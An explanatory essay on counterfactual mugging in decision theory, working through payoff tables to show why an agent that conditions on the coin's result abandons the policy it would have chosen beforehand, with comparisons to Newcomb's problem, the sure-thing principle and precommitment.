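# Counterfactual mugging and dynamic inconsistency: why an agent that updates on the coin stops valuing the other branch

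## The thought experiment and the concepts it needs

Counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. The agent has good reason to accept a bet before a coin lands, but no obvious reason to pay once it has lost.

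Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails. Omega had decided before the toss that on tails it would ask you for $100. On heads it would have paid you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Do you hand over the $100?

The decision tree starts with the coin toss, which has two branches, each with probability 0.5. On the tails branch, you choose whether to pay $100 or refuse and lose nothing. On the heads branch, you make no choice. Omega works out what you would have done on tails and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid, or nothing if you would have refused.

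| What you would do on tails | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column shows Nesov's calculation, 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Anyone who judges the deal before the toss should want to be someone who pays.

After the coin lands tails, the judgement reverses. The agent can no longer win the $10,000 and must choose between losing $100 and losing nothing. Nesov grants that paying seems absurd at that point, and he ends by asking whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit can be an example of winning. He told a commenter that he had designed the puzzle so that the decision he thought correct would look like a loss.

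### Earlier relatives of the problem

Readers of LessWrong already knew Omega from Newcomb's problem, the subject of an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In that problem, Omega sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if Omega predicted that you would take both. Nesov remarked that in puzzles of this kind you can pretend that your decision determines what Omega did in the past, then choose the option with the best outcome. This method fails in counterfactual mugging when the coin lands tails, because you can see both outcomes and paying is the worse one.

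Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, discussed counterfactual mugging in July 2009 in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can’t Solve*. He swapped the sides of the coin and raised the payment to $1,000 and the prize to $1,000,000. He first credited the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, then corrected himself, saying that Nesov had invented it independently and that Drescher's book has a related dilemma. Drescher makes both of Newcomb's boxes transparent. The large box contains its million only if Omega predicts that you will take that box alone whether you see it full or empty, and Omega errs 1% of the time. An agent looking at an empty box is in much the same position as one who has heard "tails". It can see that the prize is missing, and Omega would have put the prize there only for an agent willing to act against its visible interest.

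Yudkowsky thought the right answer was obviously to pay, because an agent that expected many such problems would rewrite itself to pay. But he admitted he had no general theory that gives this answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but could not state formally how a choice made in one state of knowledge should follow the choice he would have made in another.

### What the stipulations rule out

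Many first reactions to the problem are ways around it, and Nesov's conditions close most of them off.

Omega is honest, so the agent can rule out fraud. In real life, a stranger who told this story would almost certainly be a swindler, and one commenter pointed out that an agent that habitually paid would lose on average if it was too likely to mistake con men for Omega. In the problem, the agent is certain that the coin was tossed and that Omega would have given a payer the money on heads. Nesov also specifies that the agent's decision on tails affects nothing else in the world, so paying earns it no gratitude or protection.

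The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose Omega is right with probability p, whether the agent is disposed to pay or refuse. On heads, a payer receives $10,000 with probability p, and a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 1 − p. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 5,000p − 50 dollars and that of refusing is 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better when p exceeds 0.505. A commenter on Nesov's post calculated the same 50.5% threshold for a version of Newcomb's problem with stakes in the same ratio of 100 to 1. The usual calculation assumes Omega is always right, which simplifies the arithmetic without changing the problem's structure. The thought experiment leaves open how Omega makes its prediction. Omega might run a full simulation of you, or might only need to check which decision theory you follow.

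Repetition would make the problem easy. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that an agent who meets Omega repeatedly should pay, because paying now improves its chance of $10,000 in the next round. One commenter calculated that, for an agent that has already heard "tails", becoming a payer is worth $4,950 times the chance of meeting such a deal again, minus the $100 due now, so the chance must exceed about 2% for paying to be worthwhile. Nesov sets that chance to zero. When somebody asked about further rounds, he answered that Omega leaves the galaxy as soon as the transaction is over.

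You also hear of the deal too late to prepare for it. Nesov observes that with advance notice, you could sign a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you fail to pay Omega its $100. On tails you would then pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000, and Omega, foreseeing this, would pay you on heads. Philosophers call a stronger device binding. The contract only changes the payoffs of your later decision, while binding fixes the act in advance so that you cannot reconsider it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who takes the term from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), describes it as turning your future self into an automaton that executes the plan. Hardly anyone disputes that an agent with the chance to commit itself should take it. The dispute is about an agent that never had the chance and can only reconstruct what it would have judged before the toss.

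Nesov's remaining condition is that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically all worlds, and he tells the reader to disregard the rest. He needs this condition because, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world. If such an event decided the toss, another version of you would really be collecting $10,000 because you are a payer, and $100 would be a small price for that person's gain. Under Nesov's condition, nobody in another world receives the money. A branch of the problem is one of the two ways the coin can land, with everything that follows from it, whether or not it occurs in any world.

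A deterministic coin can still be fair for the purposes of the calculation, because the 0.5 describes the agent's ignorance. According to a reply under the post, the calculation would hold even if Omega said that it would toss the coin in a thousand years and already foresaw tails. Another commenter added that Omega's foreknowledge must play no part in its decision to make the offer. If Omega offered the deal only when it foresaw tails, no agent who paid would ever collect the reward, and the expected gain of $4,950 would not exist.

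### Why the sums can use dollars

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The sums above assume that utility is linear in dollars, meaning that each further dollar is worth as much as the last, so winning $10,000 is exactly 100 times as good as losing $100 is bad. Real people do not value money this way, but the assumption is a convention for problems of this sort, as a commenter on Nesov's post noted. It lets us treat dollar amounts as utilities, and it rules out ordinary caution about risk as an explanation for refusing to pay.

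The conflict doesn't depend on utility being linear in money. On tails, any agent that prefers more money to less does better by refusing. Before the toss, even a fairly cautious agent favours paying. For example, an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth w, a standard model of diminishing returns, gains from the deal whenever (w − 100)(w + 10,000) is greater than w², which holds for any wealth above about $101.

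The dollars also stand in for everything else the agent cares about. One commenter said he would pay because breaking a promise would damage his integrity, though the agent in Nesov's story has made no promise. Someone replied by asking whether integrity would still require him to comply if Omega asked him to murder fifteen people instead of paying $100. The point was that a reason to pay has to come from how the agent makes decisions, and that adding another value to the tails outcome only changes the amounts at stake.

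### Probabilities, acts and policies

Before Omega speaks, the agent's probabilities for heads and tails are 0.5 each. These are its prior probabilities, the ones it holds before taking an observation into account. The observation here is Omega's announcement that the coin landed tails. The agent updates on it by conditioning, the Bayesian rule that sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. In symbols, P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E). With heads for A and tails for E, the numerator is zero because the coin cannot land both ways. The agent's posterior probabilities, the ones it holds after the announcement, are therefore 0 for heads and 1 for tails.

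There are good reasons to revise beliefs like this. Schwarz cites a well-known argument by Greaves and Wallace (2006), that conditioning maximises the expected accuracy of one's future beliefs. An agent that planned to stay at 0.5 after hearing "tails" from a source it trusted completely would be planning to be inaccurate. (Schwarz adds that it is controversial to treat future accuracy as a reason for choosing a plan of belief.)

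Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Paul Weirich points out in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* that an option's expected utility may change when the agent's beliefs or desires change, because the probabilities represent the beliefs and the utilities represent the desires. Seeing the coin land tails changes only the beliefs. Being a payer has an expected utility of $4,950 under the prior and −$100 under the posterior, which assigns heads a probability of zero.

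An act is something the agent does at a particular point, such as handing over $100 on hearing "tails". A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent might hear "heads" or "tails" but has a choice only on "tails", so there are two policies, shown in the two rows of the table. Omega's payment depends on the policy, so an agent whose policy is to pay on tails receives $10,000 on heads, even though it hands over nothing there. An updateless agent chooses by the prior value of policies instead of the posterior value of acts, so it pays on tails.

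The two established theories of choice evaluate acts. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. They disagree about Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is a sign that Omega has filled it. Yudkowsky remarks in *Timeless Decision Theory* that disputes between the two theories have continued for decades.

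On tails, though, agents guided by CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. The CDT agent refuses because handing over $100 cannot cause anything to happen on the heads branch. The EDT agent refuses because it already knows it will not get the $10,000, so paying would not be evidence of a better outcome. The LessWrong wiki entry gives the same verdict for both. The disagreement between the two theories about causes and evidence therefore cannot explain the reversal.

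### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a situation, it chooses the act it would have chosen for that situation in advance. In the comments on Nesov's post, a reader called MBlume said that, for a rational agent, asking what you would do in a situation should be the same as asking what you would like to commit to doing in it. An agent that favours paying before the toss but refuses on tails answers the two questions differently. Another reader replied, in effect, that answering the two questions uses different information, and that he saw no reason to use any information except what he had now.

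The best-known failure of dynamic consistency is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in how people value delayed rewards. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward A after a delay of D days at A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. If k is 0.2, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7, about $14.3, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2, about $15.3, so an agent offered the choice plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, which is worth about $91.7, so the agent takes the $100 even though it has learned nothing new. Its plan failed because the formula discounts a one-day wait more when the wait starts now than when it starts in a month. An exponential discounter, who multiplies value by the same factor for every day of delay, would rank the two sums the same way on both dates.

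The mugged agent does not discount at all, so a dollar is worth as much to it after the toss as before. If Omega withheld the result for a year, the agent would still favour paying. In Weirich's terms, the discounter's reversal comes from desire, through the way it values delay, while the mugged agent's comes entirely from belief. Exponential discounting would prevent the discounter's reversal, but the mugged agent has no comparable taste to correct, and its beliefs about the coin are true.

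## How conditioning removes the unobserved branch from the calculation

The agent's beliefs about the coin are correct both before and after Omega speaks, so the reversal must come from how those beliefs enter the calculation.

### The update, row by row

The first table sets out the deal by branch, with each payoff multiplied by the branch's prior probability.

| Branch | Prior probability | If you pay on tails | If you refuse on tails |
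|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | 0.5 × $0 = $0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 × −$100 = −$50 | 0.5 × $0 = $0 |
| Total | 1 | $4,950 | $0 |

Omega then announces tails. The agent sets the probability of heads to zero, so the heads row contributes nothing to either column and the totals become −$50 for paying and $0 for refusing. The agent then divides the remaining probability, 0.5 for tails, by itself so that the probabilities sum to one again. This doubles the totals to −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing.

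| Branch | Posterior probability | If you pay | If you refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 0 × $10,000 = $0 | 0 × $0 = $0 |
| Tails | 1 | 1 × −$100 = −$100 | 1 × $0 = $0 |
| Total | 1 | −$100 | $0 |

The rescaling doesn't affect the choice, because doubling two numbers never changes which is larger. The ranking flips when the agent zeroes the heads row, which removes $5,000 from the expected value of paying and nothing from the expected value of refusing.

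After learning that the coin landed tails, the agent still believes that Omega would have given a payer $10,000 on heads. But its calculation no longer includes the off-branch value, meaning the value of what happens in the branch it has learned is not actual. A bigger prize would not change this, because the agent now multiplies any finite prize on heads by a probability of zero, so it would refuse to give up one cent on tails for a billion dollars on heads.

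### Why evidence about Omega's prediction does not help

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantities that the two established theories maximise as follows.

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

Here E is the expected value, U is utility, D is the decision, d is one of the available acts and obs is what the agent has observed. The "do" marks an intervention, which treats the act as if someone had set it from outside, so that it carries no information about what normally causes it. EDT has no such marker and treats the act as evidence like any other. Both formulas condition on obs, which in the mugging is "tails".

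CDT recommends refusing to pay, because handing over $100 causes a loss of $100 and nothing else. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, reaches the same conclusion for a version with a $1 payment and a $10 prize, and adds that an agent cannot both take the act CDT recommends and have the policy that does best in expectation.

EDT takes more explaining, because paying on tails is evidence about Omega's prediction, just as taking only the opaque box is in Newcomb's problem. If the agent pays, then Omega very probably predicted that it would. The agent can accept this and still find no reason to pay, because on tails the prediction makes no difference to what it receives:

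E[U | pay, tails] = P(Omega predicted paying | pay, tails) × (−$100) + P(Omega predicted refusing | pay, tails) × (−$100) = −$100

The two probabilities sum to one, so the expected value of paying is −$100 whatever they are. Omega's prediction affects the payoff only if the coin lands heads, and an agent that has updated on tails assigns heads probability zero.

Before the agent learns how the coin landed, CDT and EDT can give different answers. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki article by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, describes a case in which Omega scans the agent in order to simulate it. A CDT agent that can commit itself before the scan will commit to paying, because its choice will affect what the scan finds. If it can commit only after the scan, it refuses even though it does not yet know the coin's result, because it can no longer affect the prediction. An EDT agent agrees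 to pay at either time and changes its mind only when it hears "tails". In the table, q is the CDT agent's credence, after the scan, that Omega has predicted paying.

| Agent and time of decision | Value of paying on tails | Value of refusing on tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, before the scan | $4,950 | $0 |
| CDT, after the scan, coin unknown | $5,000q − $50 | $5,000q |
| EDT, coin unknown | $4,950 | $0 |
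| CDT or EDT, after hearing "tails" | −$100 | $0 |

The EDT row assumes that the agent regards its decision as correlated with Omega's simulation. The usual statement of the problem includes this assumption, but abramdemski and JoshuaFox point out that an EDT agent need not make it.

MacDermott and colleagues observe that evaluating the policy instead of the act makes no difference if the agent still conditions on the coin. Given that the coin landed tails, the policy of paying on tails is worth −$100, the same as the act of paying.

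### A reversal by degrees

Suppose an EDT agent has some evidence about the coin but has not heard the result, and must settle now what it will do on tails. Let e be its credence in heads. Paying brings $10,000 if the coin landed heads and costs $100 if it landed tails, so paying is better when

10,000e > 100(1 − e), that is, when 10,100e > 100, or e > 1/101.

If the agent assigns probability e to heads, paying is worth 10,100e − 100 dollars. This value falls by $101 for each percentage point of confidence the agent shifts to tails, and it reaches zero when e is slightly under 1%.

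| Credence in heads | Expected value of paying on tails |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.1 | $910 |
| 0.02 | $102 |
| 1/101 | $0 |
| 0.001 | −$89.90 |
| 0 | −$100 |

Suppose the agent receives a series of independent hints, each twice as likely if the coin landed tails as if it landed heads. Each hint doubles the odds in favour of tails. After six hints the odds are 64 to 1, and paying is still worth about $55. After the seventh the odds are 128 to 1 and paying is worth about −$22, so the agent switches from paying to refusing.

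If the agent stands to lose c on tails and win b on heads, and the predictor is perfect, paying is worthwhile when the probability of heads is above c/(b + c). This threshold is 1/11 in Casper's version. An unreliable predictor raises it. If Omega is right with probability p, the threshold for the original stakes is 1/(1 + 100(2p − 1)), which is 1/99 when p = 0.99. At p = 0.505, the threshold is 1/2, so an agent facing a fair toss breaks even by paying.

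One might have blamed the reversal on the agent's certainty, and advised it never to let a probability fall all the way to zero. The arithmetic doesn't support that diagnosis. An agent that keeps a credence of 0.001 in heads refuses too. Absolute certainty matters only in that it makes the refusal immune to the size of the prize. With any positive credence in heads, some finite prize would be large enough to make paying worthwhile, but a credence of zero is below c/(b + c) for every finite b. (An agent that suspects it may be Omega's simulation has a separate reason to keep some credence in heads.)

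A CDT agent deciding after the scan shows no such gradual change. It treats the heads payoff as the same whether it pays or not, so paying has an expected cost of 100(1 − e) dollars, where e is its credence in heads. It therefore prefers not to pay unless it is certain of heads.

### When planning and conditioning agree

Conditioning usually doesn't make people abandon good plans, because of how the value of a policy breaks up into parts.

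Let π be a policy and π(o) the act that it assigns to the observation o. The policy's prior value is

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × E[U | o, π],

where the sum runs over every observation the agent might make. Each term is the probability of an observation multiplied by the expected utility given that observation. As written, both factors could depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do after observations it never makes. Two conditions exclude this.

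- The payoff condition: the expected utility given o depends only on the act chosen at o. We can then write it as u(o, a), where a is that act.
- The probability condition: the probability of o is the same under every policy. We can then write it as P(o).

When both hold, the value of the policy becomes

V(π) = Σ P(o) × u(o, π(o)).

Now each act appears in exactly one term, so the agent can make the total as large as possible by maximising the terms one at a time. To prove it, let π\* be a policy that assigns to every observation an act with the highest u(o, a). For any other policy π,

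V(π\*) − V(π) = Σ P(o) × [u(o, π\*(o)) − u(o, π(o))] ≥ 0,

because no probability is negative and, by the choice of π\*, no bracket is negative either. So the acts that are best after each observation together make up a best plan. The converse holds as well. Suppose that a policy assigns to some observation with positive probability an act that falls short of the best one there by an amount g. Replacing that one act leaves every other term alone and raises the total by P(o) × g, so the policy was not a best plan to begin with.

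The quantity u(o, a) is the posterior expected utility of act a given observation o, and a conditioning agent that sees o chooses the act that maximises it. Under the two conditions, then, an agent that plans in advance will do the same thing as an agent that waits, conditions and then chooses. They can differ only when acts tie or when the prior gives the observation zero probability.

A farmer will hear a weather forecast and must then harvest at once or wait a week. Harvesting at once earns $500. Waiting earns $800 if the week stays dry and $100 if it rains. The forecast will be "wet" with probability 0.4, in which case the chance of rain is 0.8, and "dry" with probability 0.6, in which case the chance of rain is 0.1.

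A farmer who decides after the forecast has one simple calculation for each forecast. After "wet", waiting is worth 0.2 × $800 + 0.8 × $100 = $240, so harvesting is better. After "dry", waiting is worth 0.9 × $800 + 0.1 × $100 = $730, so waiting is better. A farmer who plans before the forecast has to compare four policies.

| If "wet" | If "dry" | Prior value |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Harvest | 0.4 × $500 + 0.6 × $500 = $500 |
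| Harvest | Wait | 0.4 × $500 + 0.6 × $730 = $638 |
| Wait | Harvest | 0.4 × $240 + 0.6 × $500 = $396 |
| Wait | Wait | 0.4 × $240 + 0.6 × $730 = $534 |

The best policy is to harvest on "wet" and wait on "dry", as the two small sums showed. With ten possible forecasts, the planner would have to compare 1,024 policies, while the farmer who waits for the forecast would still make only one comparison. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) traces backward induction and dynamic programming, the standard methods for solving a long problem from its last step, to two properties: dynamic consistency and what economists call consequentialism. Consequentialism here means that an agent's later preferences ignore whatever would have happened under events that did not occur, and it is unrelated to the term's use in ethics. Expected utility with Bayesian updating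 is compatible with both properties.

The farmer example also shows why keeping to a plan requires Bayes' rule in particular. Suppose that on hearing "dry" the farmer misjudged the chance of rain as 0.5. Waiting would then seem worth $450, the farmer would harvest after either forecast, and the average income would drop from $638 to $500. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. They prove that an expected-utility agent that adopts new probabilities after each event it thought possible will keep to its plans only if those probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule gives. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, had earlier derived both expected utility and Bayesian updating from a single set of axioms for conditional choice.

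The mugging looks paradoxical if consistency between plans and later choices is what justifies Bayes' rule, because an agent loses that consistency by following the rule.

### The sure-thing principle

The economists' results go back to the sure-thing principle, which the statistician L. J. Savage introduced in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage imagined a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman works out that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. He concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

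In Savage's formal version, if two options have the same outcomes whenever an event E does not occur, a preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when E occurs. The agent may cross out the part where the options agree and compare the rest. A conditioning agent does this when it zeroes a row of the table, which is harmless as long as the row is the same for every option.

*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a LessWrong post, gives a closely related assumption called Independence. Let A and B be things that might happen in one possible world, and C and D things that might happen in another. If you prefer A and C together to B and C together, you must also prefer A and D to B and D. Without this assumption, an agent could not calculate expected utility by valuing each possible world separately and then taking the weighted average.

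A commenter proposed a counterexample to Independence. Someone choosing between a Nintendo and a PlayStation would want the console that fits the game they have. The reply was that the console and the game are in the same world, whereas Independence concerns outcomes in different worlds. If you own the game only when the coin lands heads and the console only when it lands tails, you can never use them together.

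### Where the mugging departs from the ordinary case

We can put the mugging into the same form. On tails you either lose $100 or keep it, and on heads you receive either $10,000 or nothing. This gives four combinations, each with an expected value under the prior.

| | Heads: receive $10,000 | Heads: receive nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tails: lose $100 | $4,950 (what a payer gets) | −$50 (not on offer) |
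| Tails: keep $100 | $5,000 (not on offer) | $0 (what a refuser gets) |

Within each column, keeping the $100 is better by $50, as Independence requires. An agent that reasons from the posterior compares the two rows as if it could choose between them while staying in one column. But Omega offers only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ on both heads and tails, so there is no shared outcome to cancel. The agent has to compare the two cells as wholes, and under the prior the top-left cell is better.

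So someone who pays does not violate the sure-thing principle, and needs no unusual taste for money or risk. Nor can a refuser appeal to the principle in the way Savage's businessman did. It is better to be a refuser if the coin lands tails, but better to be a payer if it lands heads, and when the two cases point in different directions the businessman's argument has no conclusion. (A CDT agent deciding after the scan can make the argument, because it regards the heads payoff as settled and so sees refusing as better on tails and no worse on heads.)

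In terms of the two conditions, the probability condition holds. The coin is fair whatever the agent's policy, so "tails" always has probability 0.5. The payoff on tails also depends only on the act on tails. The trouble is confined to the heads term, where the payoff depends on π(tails), an act that belongs to a different observation:

V(π) = 0.5 × (payoff on heads, given π(tails)) + 0.5 × (payoff on tails, given π(tails))

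The same act appears in both terms, so the agent cannot maximise them separately. The agent that conditions on tails maximises the second term and leaves the first to come out as it may. (This assigns the dependence to the payoff condition because the agent sees only "heads" or "tails". If we counted the arrival of the $10,000 as a further observation, the same dependence would turn up in the probability of that observation.)

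We can test the diagnosis by removing the link between paying on tails and being rewarded on heads. Suppose Omega gives $10,000 on heads to everyone, whether or not they would pay, and still asks for $100 on tails. Paying then has a prior value of $4,950 and refusing has a prior value of $5,000, so the planner refuses. The agent that conditions on tails also refuses. The conflict disappears even though the coin, the sums of money and the update are unchanged.

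A story in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* depends on the same point. You come home to find that your friend Bob, acting on your behalf, spent $100 on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. He picked the losing one and wants his $100 back. Several readers thought you owed him the money, and one asked whether they would also pay Omega. Another reader doubted that the cases matched, because the story doesn't say whether Bob would have given you the winnings only if you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. If he would have given you the prize regardless, the payoff condition holds, and planning ahead gives you no reason to repay him, though friendship may. If the prize depended on your willingness to repay, the case has the same structure as the mugging.

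The link between branches does not require a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a card game equivalent to the mugging. Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who tries to work out which she has. Suppose the cards are equally likely, Bob understands how Alice plays, and she loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob assigns to her card being high.

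If Alice holds a low card, she does best to show it. Bob's probability for "high" then drops to zero and she loses nothing, whereas hiding the card would leave him at 0.5 and lose her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses a dollar whenever she holds a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, she loses 25 cents every time. The low card corresponds to tails because there she accepts a loss for the sake of the other case, and what she loses with a high card depends on what she does with a low one. To play well, she needs what *Embedded Agency* calls an observation counterfactual, an account of what would happen if she had observed something different. Once she conditions on the low card, the high card has probability zero, so the dollar she would lose with it no longer counts in her calculation.

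Hanany and Klibanoff's axiom also provides an answer to the paradox about Bayes' rule and dynamic consistency. It compares the planned option only with alternatives that have the same consequences outside the observed event, because they hold that dynamic consistency is relevant only when other things are equal. Their example is a bettor who divides a fixed budget among bets on various events. Once one of the events has occurred, it would have been better to put everything on that one, and it would be absurd to demand that the bettor think otherwise.

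In the mugging, the observed event is tails, and paying and refusing have different consequences outside it, so the axiom doesn't apply to the choice between them. An agent can satisfy the axiom and still be dynamically inconsistent in the broader sense, by refusing to pay on tails when it would have chosen in advance to pay. Hanany and Klibanoff's justification of Bayes' rule still holds, but it doesn't cover choices like this one. The bettor isn't irrational for wishing that all the money had gone on the winner, but can't go back and change the bets. The mugged agent can still choose whether to pay, so comparing it to the bettor is an incomplete defence of refusal.

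Other reversals come from preferences that break the sure-thing principle. Hanany and Klibanoff discuss a version of Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn problem, in which 40 of 120 balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a $1 bet on black to a $1 bet on red. When both bets also pay $1 on yellow, they typically prefer the bet on red, because they know that exactly 80 balls are red or yellow. In Hanany and Klibanoff's example, the agent considers every probability of red from 1/4 to 5/12 and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over that range. The bet on black is then worth $1/3, compared with $1/4 for red, but when yellow also pays, the bet on black is worth $7/12, compared with $2/3 for red.

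Suppose the agent now learns that the ball is not yellow, and conditions each of its probabilities on that. A bet on black is then worth at least 4/9 and a bet on red at least 3/7, whatever yellow would have paid, so the agent picks black in both cases and abandons its plan in the second. As in the mugging, an unobserved event mattered to the plan but dropped out of the calculation on conditioning. In the ball example, the two bets pay the same on yellow, and the agent's dislike of unknown odds links yellow to the other colours. The mugged agent has ordinary preferences, which value each branch separately, so the link between its branches comes from Omega instead.

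### When the policy changes what the agent sees

The probability condition can fail on its own. MacDermott and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. If the large box is empty, you are free to take the $1,000 in the small one.

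| Policy on seeing the large box full | Probability of seeing it full | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The payoff condition holds in this problem, because once you see a full box, what you receive depends only on what you do then. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so both CDT and EDT recommend it. But your policy also affects how likely you are to see a full box, and an agent that conditions on having seen one treats that as settled. An agent that plans to take both gains $1,000 in the 1% of cases where the box is full, or $10 on average. Its plan also lowers the chance of a full box by 98 percentage points, and each point is worth $9,990, so it loses $979,020 on average.

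EDT fails to reproduce the plan for a different reason in each problem. In the transparent-box problem, the box's contents already reveal the prediction, so the agent's act provides no further evidence of what was predicted. In the mugging, the agent's act on tails is still evidence about the prediction, but the prediction does not affect the payoff on tails.

A threat has the same structure as the transparent boxes. In an example from abramdemski and JoshuaFox, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only adds to her loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft costs her $10 and retaliating costs another $30, and that Bob steals with probability 0.02 if she would retaliate and 0.9 if she would not. After a theft, retaliating raises her loss from $10 to $40. But before Bob decides whether to steal, her expected loss is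 $0.80 if she would retaliate and $9 if she would not.

Some versions of the transparent boxes problem have the predictor fill the large box if and only if it predicts that you will take that box alone, without specifying what you see. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent could then resolve to take the large box alone exactly when it is empty. The prediction would be wrong every time, contradicting the premise that the predictor is accurate. They solve this by letting accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule for deciding, but never on the decision itself. Counterfactual mugging already meets this requirement, because Omega predicts the agent's response to one observation, "tails", and the prediction doesn't affect whether the agent makes that observation.

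The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and later Judea Pearl, showed that Savage's principle is likewise valid only when the act leaves the probability of the event unchanged. A businessman whose purchase would change who wins the election can't reason by cases the way Savage described.

### What becomes of Bayes' rule

The agent makes no error of belief by updating on the coin. It correctly believes that the coin landed tails, and the values it then assigns to paying and refusing are also correct. Given tails, paying leaves the agent $100 worse off, just as taking both transparent boxes, given that they are full, brings in an extra $1,000.

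An agent that still assigned heads a probability of 0.5 after Omega announced tails would do badly in everyday choices. Suppose a bookmaker then offers a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. The agent would value the ticket at $50, so it would buy it and be certain to lose $40.

An agent that ranks policies by their prior value makes no such mistake, even though it too multiplies by 0.5. It asks what happens if it buys the ticket on hearing "tails". It would then buy only when the coin had landed tails, when the ticket is worthless, so the policy costs 0.5 × $40 = $20 on average and the agent declines. The same agent pays Omega, because the policy of paying on tails does bring in money on heads. It can therefore include heads in its calculation without believing that the coin might have landed that way. (Some writers go further and read the retained 0.5 as a measure of how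 much the agent cares about the heads branch.)

The agent departs from the plan after updating, when it ranks its acts only by posterior expected utility. That ranking was enough for the farmer because the policy's value was a sum of separate terms, and the posterior held everything relevant to the term in question. In the mugging, the act on tails also determines whether the agent receives $10,000 on heads, and the ranking leaves that payoff out.

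## What the conflict between earlier and later choices costs

Suppose that, unlike in Nesov's version, Omega explains the rules a week before the toss. The agent can then predict what it will do on tails and calculate what its change of mind will cost.

### The price of binding

An agent that conditions on what it sees knows that it will refuse on tails. Omega knows this too and will pay it nothing on heads, so the agent expects $0. If it could bind itself to pay, it would expect $4,950. Let f be a fee for the binding, due however the coin lands. The deal is then worth

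0.5 × ($10,000 − f) + 0.5 × (−$100 − f) = $4,950 − f,

so the agent gains by accepting any fee below $4,950.

If the agent pays a $4,900 fee to bind itself before the coin toss, it ends up $5,100 ahead on heads and $5,000 behind on tails, an average gain of $50. Without that commitment, it would refuse to pay the $100 on tails. It will therefore spend 49 times that amount to make sure it later pays the $100. An agent that kept to its plan without being bound would avoid the fee and gain $4,950 on average.

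If Omega is right with probability p, binding yourself to pay is worth 10,000p − 5,050 dollars. That is $4,850 when Omega is right 99% of the time, $2,450 at 75%, and nothing at the 50.5% threshold.

The agent will buy the binding only if it foresees that it would otherwise refuse to pay on tails. If it wrongly expects to keep to its plan, it will decline the binding, refuse on tails and collect nothing on heads. The binding must also be irrevocable, because a bound agent that hears "tails" would pay up to $100 for its release. If anyone sold releases for $60, Omega would foresee that the agent would buy one and would pay nothing on heads.

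*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes an alternative to CDT and EDT, objects that precommitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources. Its example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, in which an agent is dying in the desert and a driver will take it to the city only if it will give her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, agents following CDT or EDT see nothing to gain by paying. They know this in advance, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

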